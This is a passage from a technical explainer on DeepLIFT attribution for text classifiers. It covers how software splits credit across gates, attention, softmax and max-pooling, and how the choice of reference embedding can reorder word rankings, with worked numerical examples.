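The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory c_{t−1} remains, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content g enters. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. The gates and the signals they multiply depend on the text, so all of them can differ from their reference activations.

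The Linear and Rescale rules do not cover a product of two varying quantities. For a gate a and a signal b, the difference to explain has three parts:

ab − a⁰b⁰ = a⁰Δb + b⁰Δa + ΔaΔb

The first part comes from the change in the signal and the second from the change in the gate. The third exists only because both changed, and the methods differ mainly in how they assign it.

If a gate goes from 1 to 3 and a signal goes from 0 to 2, their product rises from 0 to 6, and the three parts of that rise are 2, 0 and 4. (Real gates do not exceed 1, but whole numbers make the arithmetic easier.)

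Poerner and colleagues treat the gate as a fixed weight, so the signal receives all 6 and the gate nothing. They took this approach from Leila Arras and co-workers, who developed it for LRP on LSTMs. In this example, the contributions still add up to the change in the product because the signal's reference activation is zero. If the signal went from 1 to 2 instead, the product would rise by 5. A weight fixed at the gate's actual value of 3 would give the signal 3, and the remaining 2, which is b⁰Δa, would be assigned to neither.

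Ancona and colleagues also pass contributions through the gate, using the ordinary derivative of the product. In the main example, the gate receives 2 × 2 = 4 and the signal receives 2 × 3 = 6. These contributions add up to 10 instead of 6 because both factors receive the shared part of 4 in full.

A symmetric split gives each factor half of the shared part:

C(a) = Δa × (b + b⁰) / 2

C(b) = Δb × (a + a⁰) / 2

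The gate now receives 2 × 1 = 2 and the signal 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the difference of 6. These shares are Shapley values, like the ones RevealCancel assigns to positive and negative groups. Captum's current source code uses this rule for products. According to a comment in that code, the rule comes from DeepExplainer, the DeepLIFT implementation in SHAP, a library for estimating Shapley values.

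### What the choice does to a ranking

The treatment of gates matters most for words that change how the network uses other words. Take the review "boring at first, but brilliant", and suppose that "boring" leaves a value of −2 in a memory cell that would hold 0 on the reference. At "but", the forget gate is 0.1, compared with 0.9 on the reference, so the network discards most of the complaint. The cell ends up at −0.2 instead of 0. Assume for simplicity that the memory depends only on "boring" and the gate only on "but":

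| Treatment of the product | boring | but | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate as a fixed weight | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary derivative | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Symmetric split | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

If "brilliant" contributes 0.5 through another cell, it ranks first when the gate is treated as a fixed weight and falls below "but" under the symmetric split. Both treatments credit the words that supplied the content still in memory, and the symmetric split also credits the words that changed what the network kept. In a real LSTM, "but" can also add new content to the memory, so its score would not necessarily be zero with fixed gates.

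There is a good case for crediting the gates in a faithful ranking, because the text would have had a lower positive score if "but" had left the gate open. But the symmetric split gives "boring" a negative score five times as large as its remaining effect in memory. A reader who wants to know which words still affect the prediction may find the fixed-weight scores more useful.

Poerner and colleagues chose fixed weights partly because Ancona and colleagues had obtained poor results when they included gates in the backward pass. But the DeepLIFT results came from a rule that counts the shared part twice, so they are not evidence against the symmetric split. Kundaje Lab says it has not studied whether fixed weights are appropriate, and recommends DeepExplainer for networks with gates or attention. Poerner and colleagues did not test DeepExplainer, so their DeepLIFT results on gated networks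 apply only to the fixed-weight version.

The symmetric split agrees exactly with Integrated Gradients for a single product, because the average of b along a straight line is (b + b⁰) / 2. The two can differ in a deeper network. For Ancona and colleagues' function max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂), with inputs 3 and 2 and a reference of zeros, the symmetric split gives each input 2, which adds up to the correct total of 4. Integrated Gradients instead gives x₁ twice as much as x₂, because the first factor stays at zero for the first third of the path.

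### Attention

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply varying quantities in every attention layer. For each position, the network uses the current activations to compute three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query by another's key to get an attention score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted sum of the values.

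Both steps are matrix products, whose entries are sums of ordinary products. Captum's rule computes the multiplier for one matrix from the average of the other matrix's actual and reference values. This is equivalent to applying the symmetric split to each ordinary product.

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 on the reference to 0.9 on the text, and the value it multiplies rises from 0 to 2. The product rises by 1.8. The weight receives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the value receives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. With ordinary derivatives they would receive 0.8 and 1.8, a total of 2.6.

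In the first layer, the 1.4 goes to the word at the position that supplied the value. The 0.4 goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so it can reach the word at the attending position and any word that position could attend to. A word can therefore rank high because of its own content or because it affected how much attention another word received. In later layers, each position already mixes information from several words, so DeepLIFT has to trace both shares back through the earlier layers.

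### Softmax in four steps

A softmax has many inputs and many outputs, so the Rescale rule does not apply to it directly. Captum breaks it into four operations:

1. Subtract the largest score from all the scores. This *shift* prevents very large numbers and does not change the result.
2. Take the exponential of each shifted score, using the Rescale rule.
3. Add up the exponentials, using the Linear rule.
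4. Divide each exponential by the sum, using a symmetric split between numerator and denominator.

An example with two positions shows why the division matters. Their values are 4 and 0 in both runs. On the reference, both attention scores are 0, the weights are ½ and ½, and the output is 2. On the text, the second score falls to about −1.1, so its exponential is ⅓. The weights become ¾ and ¼, and the output rises to 3.

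Only the second score has changed, so it should receive the whole increase of 1. The four steps produce this result. The smaller exponential reduces the sum from 2 to 4/3, the smaller sum raises the first weight by ¼, and multiplying that ¼ by the value of 4 gives 1.

If the model uses PyTorch's built-in softmax layer, Captum applies a different rule, which divides the change in each weight by the change in the same position's score. The first weight has changed but its score has not, so the rule assigns nothing to the first position. The second weight multiplies a value of 0, so it contributes nothing either, and the increase of 1 is missing from the contribution scores. Two ways of writing the same softmax can therefore give different rankings, another instance of the dependence on implementation that Sundararajan and colleagues criticised.

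The four-step version can fail as well. Suppose the first score rises to 1.1 and the second stays at 0, which produces the same weights as before. Subtracting the largest score turns the pair into 0 and −1.1, so the change appears to be at the second position. Captum's code handles this subtraction separately for each position. Neither position gets any credit, because the first position's shifted score and the second position's original score are both unchanged. If the second score had differed very slightly between the runs, it would have received all the credit. Checking that the credit adds up to the output difference would not reveal that mistake.

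### Taking a maximum

The convolutional text classifier described earlier keeps only the highest value that each filter produces. If that value is higher on the text than on the reference, Captum assigns the whole difference to the position that has the maximum on the text. If it is lower, Captum assigns the difference to the position that had the maximum on the reference.

For example, a filter might produce 1 and 2 at two positions of the reference, and 4 and 1 at the same positions of the text. The maximum rises from 2 to 4, and the first position receives the difference of 2. The value at that position rises by 3, so its multiplier is ⅔. With an ordinary derivative, the multiplier would be 1 and the position would receive 3.

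Now suppose the filter's values at two positions are 1 and 4 on the reference, and 2 and 1 on the text. The maximum falls from 4 to 2, and the second position receives a score of −2, even though the filter responds most strongly to the text at the first position. The words at the second position score negatively because they match the filter less well than the reference did.

If the reference is the same at every position, the filter's reference values are all equal, apart from possible edge effects. The value at the highest-scoring position then differs from its reference by exactly as much as the maximum differs from its own, so the ordinary derivative also gives the correct sum. Kundaje Lab notes that a problem arises only when the reference varies by position, and has not found it important in practice. But its experience is mainly with DNA, and a reference made of real words also varies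 by position.

### When an operation has no rule

Software that calculates DeepLIFT by modifying backpropagation normally uses the ordinary derivative for any operation it does not recognise. It still produces a score for every word, but the scores may not add up to the output difference.

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the DNA analysis package tangermeme, demonstrates this on a network that predicts where a protein binds. For one output, which used only operations with known rules, the gap between the summed scores and the output difference was around 10⁻⁷. To explain another output, the tutorial multiplied that output's values by their softmax probabilities. The software had no rule for this step, and the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 references. The version of Captum used in the tutorial gave the same faulty scores without a warning.

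The error also changed which parts of the input stood out. When the tutorial inserted a weak form of the protein's binding pattern, the faulty scores highlighted it. Once the missing step had a rule, both the gaps and the highlighting nearly vanished. The network's prediction showed little sign of binding there. Plausible highlights or a plausible list of words therefore don't prove that the calculation worked.

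tangermeme suggests that gaps regularly above 0.01 point to a missing rule, while rounding usually causes gaps of 0.001 or less. These thresholds come from one kind of DNA model, and a text model with much larger class scores may need others. A small gap is also only a partial check, since in the review example the fixed-weight and symmetric treatments both gave the correct sum but ranked "but" differently.

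PyHealth uses the Rescale rule for three activation functions and ordinary derivatives for everything else. It then multiplies all the scores by one factor so that they add up to the output difference. This makes the total correct but doesn't correct how the credit is divided. The ranking stays the same if the factor is positive and reverses if it is negative. In the review example, ordinary derivatives gave "boring" −0.2 and "but" 1.6, a total of 1.4, while the true difference was −0.2. If these were the only words, PyHealth's factor would be −1/7, and "boring" would end up with about 0.03 and "but" with −0.23.

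### What current software covers

Captum's older method attaches rules to a model's named layers, so it misses operations written as plain function calls. The current code also intercepts many of these calls, including products, divisions, matrix products, exponentials and softmax. It covers squares and reciprocal square roots too, which together with products make up a common form of the normalisation step in transformers.

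PyTorch can run a whole attention step or layer normalisation as a single function, but Captum's list includes neither function. It also lacks SiLU, an activation function in many recent language models. Captum cannot reach the gates inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so a user has to rebuild the network from separate operations. Even then, using one sigmoid layer object at every time step causes an error, because Captum stores only one set of activations per layer object.

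The code gives no date or version number for the new rules. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* still describes replacement gradients for only "a small set of non-linearities". Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the download page for release 0.9.0, warns that DeepLIFT does not support every activation function. The Captum version and the way the model's attention was coded therefore both matter when a study reports a DeepLIFT ranking for a transformer.

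| Software | Product of two varying quantities | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| Kundaje Lab's package | Not supported | Yes |
| DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues | Ordinary derivative | No |
| DeepExplainer, in the SHAP library | Symmetric split | No |
| Captum, current code | Symmetric split | No |
| PyHealth | Ordinary derivative, then rescaling | No |

Only Kundaje Lab's package has RevealCancel. It handles dense and convolutional layers, and the lab tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0. According to Captum's documentation, RevealCancel will be added in a later release. None of these packages currently combines RevealCancel with rules for attention, so a DeepLIFT ranking from a transformer will almost always use Rescale at the activation functions, even where the software splits products symmetrically.

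## Why a different reference can put the words in a different order

Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference "critical" for getting useful results from DeepLIFT. The reference affects a word's score in two ways. DeepLIFT subtracts it from the word's embedding, and it also needs the run on the reference to compute the multipliers. If the reference r is the same at every position, word t with embedding e_t and multipliers m_t gets

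score(t) = m_t · (e_t − r)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The subtraction alone doesn't necessarily change the order of the words.

### When the order stays the same

Suppose every word has the same multipliers m, whatever the reference, as in a linear model that sums the embeddings of a text. A word with embedding e_t then has the score m·e_t − m·r, where r is the reference embedding. The second term is the same for every word, so changing the reference shifts all the scores by the same amount and leaves the signed ranking unchanged.

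The signs can still change. The middle column below shows three words for a reference worth 0 to the class score (m·r = 0), and the last column shows them for a reference worth 2:

| Word | Reference worth 0 | Reference worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 1 |
| decent | 1 | −1 |
| dull | −1 | −3 |

"Decent" now counts against the class because it is less positive than the reference. The ranking by absolute size also changes, with "superb" first in one column and "dull" first in the other. A list of the "most important words" based on this ranking can therefore depend on the reference even when the model is linear.

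The signed order can change if the words have different multipliers. For two words a and b,

score(a) − score(b) = m_a·e_a − m_b·e_b − (m_a − m_b)·r

and the reference drops out only if m_a equals m_b. Take a linear model that gives words in a title twice the weight of words in the body, with a single number as each word's embedding. A title word with the value 2 and a body word with the value 3 score 4 and 3 if the reference is 0. With a reference of 2, they score 0 and 1, so the body word ranks first.

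A reference that varies by position can also change the order, even if the multipliers are equal. If the reference in the table were 3 at the position of "superb" and 0 elsewhere, "superb" would score 0 and rank below "decent".

In nonlinear networks, the multipliers themselves can depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a reference of (1, 0), only x₂ differs from its reference, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. DeepLIFT gives the same scores if it splits the product symmetrically. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid because each compares the inputs with a different reference.

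### A worked example with two words

A slightly larger example shows how a change in the multipliers can reverse a ranking. A classifier of product reviews computes

score = min(1, p) + 0.5q

where p is the sum of the first embedding numbers of all the words and q is the sum of the second. One can think of p as praise, which stops counting at 1, and of q as value for money. The review consists of the words "superb", with the embedding (2, 0), and "cheap", with the embedding (0, 1). This gives p = 2, q = 1 and a score of 1.5.

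Gradient × input gives "superb" a score of 0 because p is above the cap. "Cheap" gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and ranks first.

With a reference of (0, 0) at both positions, DeepLIFT compares the review with p = 0 and q = 0. The capped part rises by 1 while p rises by 2, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of ½. "Superb" gets 2 × ½ = 1 and "cheap" gets 0.5, so their order is the reverse of the gradient's.

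Now let the reference be (0.4, 0) at both positions, as if it consisted of two mildly positive words. Its p is 0.8, close to the cap. The capped part rises by only 0.2 while p rises by 1.2, so the multiplier falls to 1/6:

- superb: (2 − 0.4) × 1/6 = 0.27
- cheap: (0 − 0.4) × 1/6 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.43

The scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 1.5 for the review and 0.8 for the reference. "Cheap" ranks first again. It loses a little credit because it contains less praise than the reference word, but "superb" loses far more because the reference already contains most of the praise that counts.

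For a general reference (r, 0) with r below ½, the multiplier of the capped part is

k = (1 − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

"Superb" scores k(2 − r) and "cheap" scores 0.5 − kr. The difference is 2k − 0.5, which depends on r only through k. The order therefore flips when k falls to ¼, which happens at r = 1/3.

| r | Multiplier k | superb | cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
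| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When r is ½ or more, the reference is itself saturated. The capped part is then 1 in both runs, so its difference is zero and DeepLIFT gives the same scores as gradient × input. DeepLIFT therefore avoids the saturation problem only if the reference lies outside the flat stretch.

The flip also requires two routes from the words to the score. If both words acted only through p, a new reference would change k equally for both, so their order would stay the same unless k reached zero and they tied. In the example, "cheap" also acts through q, which has no cap. Deep networks contain many units that saturate at different points, so a new reference can shrink the multipliers on some routes and leave others unchanged.

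The reference at which the two words switch order also depends on the rule. Integrated Gradients agrees with Rescale here because there is only one nonlinear step. RevealCancel treats the upward push from "superb" and the downward push from "cheap" separately. With the reference (0.4, 0), the upward push of 1.6 raises the capped part by 0.2 on its own and by 0.6 after the downward push, so "superb" gets the average, 0.4. The downward push of 0.4 lowers the capped part by 0.4 on its own and by 0 after the upward push. The average change is −0.2, so "cheap" gets −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. "Superb" still ranks first, and the order does not flip until r = ½.

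### A zero reference in front of layer normalisation

A reference of zeros has a peculiar effect in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often use to classify texts. For each token, BERT adds the token's embedding to a vector for its position and another for the text segment it belongs to. It then applies *layer normalisation* to the sum x, which subtracts the mean μ of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

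LN(x)_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. (BERT then multiplies and shifts the results by learned amounts, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Without ε, multiplying the whole vector by a positive number doesn't change the normalized result. The vector (3, 3, 1, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). Doubling it to (6, 6, 2, 2) also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is the same, as it is at a thousandth of the original length. Only the zero vector gives a different result, (0, 0, 0, 0). As the vector grows from zero to its actual value, the result therefore changes only in a jump at the start.

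Gradient × input measures how fast the class score changes as a word's vector grows or shrinks in proportion. If c is the factor by which the vector grows, the chain rule gives

Σ_d x_d × ∂s/∂x_d = the rate of change of s(c·x) at c = 1

Since s(c·x) does not change with c, the word's score is zero. This holds for each word because BERT normalises each position separately. If the class score were the first normalised number in the example, the gradient would be (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying by the vector gives 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0, which add up to zero. The gradient's length is 0.71, so words could still be ranked by gradient length.

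With ε included, a small remainder is left. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, derive it exactly, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, reach the same factor and speak of a "relevance collapse". Gradient × input after the normalisation shrinks by the factor

ε / (σ² + ε)

on its way back to the word's vector. If all words had the same σ, this would leave their order intact. If σ varies, words with a small σ move up. The remainder also has to survive rounding. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is small but measurable. BERT uses ε = 10⁻¹², which puts the remainder far below the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the order could be mostly rounding noise.

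Integrated Gradients with a zero reference should in principle capture the whole difference, because its path starts at the jump. But software evaluates the gradient at only a limited number of points, and Mehri and colleagues prove that the resulting sum also tends to zero as ε does. With a variance of 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and 50 evenly spaced points starting 2% of the way along the path, the sum captures about 3% of the change, because almost all of the rest occurs before the first point.

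DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two end points, so it doesn't need to sample the jump between them. In the example, the first normalised number is 0 on the reference and 1 on the text, and the word gets the full difference of 1. This only works if the software has a suitable rule for layer normalisation, and Captum has none for PyTorch's single-function version. With the ordinary derivative, every word's score is zero again, whatever the multipliers from the later layers are.

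Splitting the normalisation into steps can cause numerical errors. With a zero reference and ε = 10⁻¹², 1/√ε is a million, so the symmetric split assigns roughly +500,000 to the centred vector and −500,000 to the divisor, which have to cancel to leave 1. Rounding alone can cause errors of a few hundredths. Ali and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. With a zero reference, this gives each normalised number a contribution of (x_i − μ)/√(σ² + ε), which is exactly its difference from reference.

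### When the derivation applies

The derivation assumes that the whole vector goes to zero, including the position and segment parts. Many users set only the token's embedding to zero. The vector's direction then changes along the way, and gradient × input for that embedding no longer has to be zero. It is still zero for the whole sum, so the token embedding's score is exactly the negative of the score for the position and segment vectors together (again ignoring ε). For example, if (3, 3, 1, 1) is the sum of a token embedding (2, 3, 1, 0) and a remainder (1, 0, 0, 1), their scores with the gradient above are −0.5 and 0.5.

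The later layers must also receive only the normalised vectors, as they do after BERT's first normalisation. Many newer transformers instead normalise a copy of the vector for each layer's calculations and add the layer's output to the original. Making the original longer then changes its weight relative to what the layers add, so the scores do not have to vanish.

Ali and colleagues tested ways of treating the divisor in transformers on seven text datasets. They began with a text of unknown-word tokens, put the real words back in order of their scores, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On one set of film reviews, gradient × input reached 0.847, compared with 0.664 for a random order. Treating only the divisor as a constant raised the result to 0.907, and this change helped on all seven datasets. The test used a variant of LRP rather than DeepLIFT, but it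 supports the view that normalisation distorts gradient-based rankings. Plain gradient × input still gave a useful order in these models, as it can when ε is not too small or some condition of the derivation fails.

Mehri and colleagues tested a vision transformer by removing the highest-scoring image patches first, and found that Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient × input. Averaged over four image collections, Integrated Gradients scored 36.6 and gradient × input 37.0, where higher is better and a random order scores 26.9. This fits the argument about missed jumps, although the case isn't exactly the same because this type of network has paths around its normalisations.

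The jump also matters when choosing a reference, because references very close to zero can have different activations. For the word vector (3, 3, 1, 1), a zero reference gives a difference of 1 in the first normalised number. The tiny reference (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) normalises to (1, 1, −1, −1), the same as the word, so the difference is 0. Reversing all the signs in that reference makes the difference 2. If later layers gave every word the same fixed multipliers, all the scores would shift by the same amount and their signed order would stay the same. In a deep transformer the multipliers vary, so moving the reference slightly away from zero could change the ranking considerably.

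### Two models that behave identically

The examples so far changed the reference and kept the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, shifted the data instead. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. If c is the shift and a neuron has weights w and bias b, the new bias is b − w·c, because

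w·(x + c) + (b − w·c) = w·x + b

The gradients, the predictions and all later activations are the same in both networks. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should then be the same too, a requirement they call *input invariance*. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case because the two networks take different inputs, so Integrated Gradients can satisfy implementation invariance and still violate input invariance.

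Plain gradients passed the test. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the reference because Kindermans and colleagues set black to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, so the reference moved from 0 to −1 with the images.

They did not test DeepLIFT or text, but the same calculation applies to both. A zero reference in the shifted model is equivalent to a reference of −c in the original one. In the two-word example, let c be (−0.4, 0). The embeddings become (1.6, 0) for "superb" and (−0.4, 1) for "cheap", and the model adds 0.8 to p to make up for the two shifts, so every two-word review gets the same score as before. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives "superb" 1 and "cheap" 0.5 in the original model but 0.27 and 0.43 in the shifted one, which reverses their ranking.

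Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient × input produce the drawing for a particular digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the scores of both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The black image did not help this time, because it has the same value for every pixel and cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. The only attribution method to pass was one that derives its reference from the covariance of the data. People would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that they would spot the same manipulation in a language model, where a reversed list of words looks as plausible as the correct one.

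### Moving the reference with the data

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison "lacks fairness" because the black reference shifts with the data but the zero reference does not. When Tan shifted the zero reference by the same amount as the images, Integrated Gradients gave the original explanation again.

Older work on dividing costs calls this property *affine scale invariance*. A method has it if its scores stay the same when the input, the reference and the function all undergo the same shift or stretch. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model built for Fahrenheit and then adapted to Celsius, which should give the same scores for the same temperatures. Stretching an input multiplies its distance from the reference by some factor and divides the slope by the same factor, so the two effects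 cancel. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the property among its axioms, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of path methods that includes the formula behind Integrated Gradients.

DeepLIFT has this property too. If the reference moves with the data, every neuron in the first layer and later layers keeps the same activations as before, on both the input and the reference. Shifting the embeddings leaves their differences from the reference unchanged. Stretching them increases those differences, but the first layer's weights shrink to match. In the shifted two-word model, the old zero reference becomes (−0.4, 0), which restores the scores of 1 and 0.5.

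One of Tan's results seems to contradict this. With a cross-shaped shift, which changed only some pixels, moving the reference did not restore the original explanation. Tan plots how uncertain the model is about inputs whose pixels all have the same value, and concludes from these curves that such a shift produces an entirely new model. But the algebra above holds for any constant vector, uniform or not. After a cross-shaped shift, the inputs that correspond to the original uniform ones are no longer uniform, so the curves leave out the inputs that matter. It seems more likely that the biases or the reference were not fully adjusted, although Tan does not report this.

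The reply answers the objection mathematically, but a user still has to know that the data have shifted. With images, 0 often means black, and a change of scale is easy to see. Zero has no such meaning in an embedding space, and two models can behave identically even when one model's embeddings are shifted relative to the other's. A user who sets the reference to zero in both models can therefore get two different rankings of the same words. Using the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary as the reference would avoid this particular problem, because the average shifts with the embeddings.

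## What can serve as the reference for a text

Shrikumar and colleagues choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. This is easy to answer for handwritten digits, where they used an all-black image because black is the background of every image in the collection. The image shows no digit, and black pixels appear throughout the network's training data. DNA has no background letter, so they used two alternatives. One gave every position a blend of the four letters in their usual proportions. The other used several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averaged the resulting scores.

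No word means "nothing here", just as no DNA base does. An empty text can't serve as the reference either, because DeepLIFT needs a reference embedding for every position. Users therefore choose between artificial fillers, other texts and edited copies of the text itself.

### Fillers

The simplest references replace every word's embedding with the same vector. A word whose embedding is almost equal to that vector gets almost no credit, even if the prediction depends on it.

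With an *all-zero* reference, DeepLIFT measures how the prediction changes as the embeddings go from zero to their actual values. This reference needs no special token, but real tokens do not have all-zero embeddings, so the model has learned nothing about this input. Words with small embeddings also score close to zero, which is arbitrary unless training has kept the embeddings of unimportant words small.

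Software adds *padding tokens* to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. It normally blocks attention to these tokens, so the model doesn't learn to read them. A padding reference requires unblocking them, because otherwise the model would have no text to process. DeepLIFT then compares the original text with an equally long row of padding tokens, which the model has never learned to treat as blank. PyTorch's embedding layer can also exclude the padding token from training and leave its embedding at zero, in which case padding and all-zero references are the same. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Qwen2.5 language models use one token both for padding and for the end of a text, so a padding reference for these models is a row of end-of-text tokens.

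The *unknown-word token* stands for any word missing from the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary consists of whole words, the token appears often in training, mostly in place of rare words and names, so a reference made of these tokens resembles a text in which every word is unfamiliar. Rare words and names may then score close to zero. Models that split rare words into pieces rarely use this token, so its embedding may have changed little from its random starting value.

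The *mask token*, which marks a hidden word, seems the closest thing to a blank. BERT and similar models learn language by guessing hidden tokens from the words around them, so using masks as the reference measures the effect of revealing the words. But a text made up entirely of masks is unlike the texts used in training, because BERT's training selected only about 15% of the tokens in a text for guessing, and a classifier built on BERT usually trains on texts without any masks. A word also scores close to zero if its embedding happens to lie near that of the mask token, and this closeness need not reflect the word's meaning.

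The *mean embedding* is the average of all the token embeddings in the model's vocabulary, like the blend of DNA letters. With this reference, scores reflect how each word differs from an average vocabulary entry, and words near the average score close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues weighted the DNA letters by frequency, whereas a simple average over a vocabulary counts a rare token as much as "the". This average is usually not the embedding of any token, so the model was not trained on it either.

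### Markers and positions

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) looked for the words that express agency, meaning a focus on setting and reaching goals. Their model, BERTAgent, builds on the RoBERTa language model and gives each text a positive or negative agency score. They tried Integrated Gradients with references made of zeros, masks, padding and mean embeddings. In each reference, they kept the tokens that mark the start and end of the text and any padding already in it.

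Markers kept unchanged in the reference score zero, so the words share the whole difference in output. BERT-style classifiers usually compute the class from the activations at the start marker's position, which is another reason to keep that marker. Replacing it would change the input at that position as well as the information gathered there from the words.

Users usually keep the position vectors in the reference too, and make the reference as long as the text. Each word is then compared with a reference input at the same position, so only the word differs. If the position vectors were also set to zero, the scores would mix the effect of a word with the effect of its position.

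### Other texts

A reference can also be a real text, such as another review from the training data. DeepLIFT then attributes the difference between the model's scores for the two reviews to individual words. A real review resembles the model's training data, but the choice of any single one is arbitrary and affects the results. If both reviews have "the" as their third word, that word gets a contribution of zero, while "the" elsewhere in the review may not.

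Deep-SHAP makes the scores less dependent on chance by averaging them over many references. With N reference texts,

score(t) = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_d m⁽ⁿ⁾_{t,d} × (e_{t,d} − r⁽ⁿ⁾_{t,d})

where r⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth reference and m⁽ⁿ⁾ are the multipliers for it. The scores add up to the class score minus the references' average class score. They therefore explain what sets the text apart from the sample as a whole. A sample of all reviews and a sample of negative reviews can give different rankings, because they make different comparisons.

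Shuffled references are well established for DNA. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* uses shuffled sequences that keep the original mix of neighbouring letter pairs but break up longer patterns. The tutorial inserts two copies of a protein's binding pattern into a random sequence. With a single shuffled reference, several letters in the second copy score zero because the reference happens to have the same letters in those positions. As the number of references rises from 1 to 50, the two copies' scores become more alike, and each increase makes less difference. The tutorial recommends adding references until the scores settle, and using more for longer sequences. To compare the scores for two outputs of a model, a user should use the same references for both.

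Shuffling works less well for words than for DNA. A single DNA letter means little, so shuffling destroys most of the evidence, but a shuffled review still contains "brilliant". If a model adds up a value for each word, a shuffled review gets the same class score as the original, so the word scores add up to zero. When the scores are averaged over all possible shuffles, each word's score is its own value minus the review's average value. Three words with values of 3, 2 and 1 get scores of 1, 0 and −1, although all three support the class. A sample of other texts is therefore a better counterpart to the shuffled DNA.

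Averaging the scores is not the same as averaging the references. In the earlier product review, which consists of "superb" and "cheap", praise stops counting at 1. Suppose the sample has three references, two with (0, 0) at both positions and one with (1.2, 0):

| Reference | superb | cheap |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), used twice | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Deep-SHAP over all three | 0.67 | 0.50 |
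| Mean of the three, (0.4, 0) | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Deep-SHAP ranks "superb" first, while using the mean reference puts "cheap" first. The rankings differ because two of the three references are well below the cap, so praise can still count, but the mean of all three is close to it.

### An edited copy

An edited copy of the text can serve as the reference for narrower questions. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that has the model list the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Comparing it with a version about Sarah, a doctor in Seattle, shows which details lead the model to list golf. In an analysis with replacements of this kind, "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, "lawyer" 0.76 and "Dave" 0.47. Miglani and colleagues obtained these scores by swapping details and rerunning the model, but DeepLIFT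 can use the same kind of reference.

Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context and keep the text natural. For example, a city and its state should change together, because changing only the city could produce "Seattle, Florida", and Florida has no well-known Seattle. To compare the name "Dave" with names in general, a user can draw replacements from a list of common first names. Deleting tokens or replacing them with padding can produce inputs unlike natural text, and they warn that the model's output may then be inaccurate.

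When the reference is an edited copy of the text, DeepLIFT gives every unchanged word a score of exactly zero. This isolates the edited detail, but the other words may still matter. If the text is "not good" and the reference is "not bad", "good" receives the whole difference, although the direction of its effect depends on "not". tangermeme makes a similar point about shuffling only one stretch of a DNA sequence. The scores outside the stretch are zero by definition, and the scores inside it measure only what that stretch adds.

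The edit should also keep the number of tokens the same. If "Palm Coast" takes two tokens and "Seattle" takes one, all later words move by one position and no longer line up with their copies in the reference, so they can receive scores even though the edit did not change them.

### A neutral output

According to tangermeme, the ideal reference for DNA is a biologically plausible sequence for which the model predicts none of the activity under study. This advice combines two criteria, a neutral output and an input similar to the model's training data.

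Aghababaei and colleagues apply the first criterion to text. They want the agency score of the reference to be as close to zero as possible, because the word scores then add up to the agency score of the text. They measured the reference's score for texts of different lengths. With masks, it was fairly constant but always further from zero than with an all-zero reference. With padding and mean embeddings, it peaked for very short texts and settled at a high level for long ones. These two came closer to zero than the all-zero reference only in a narrow range between 10 and 20 tokens. They chose the all-zero reference partly for this reason.

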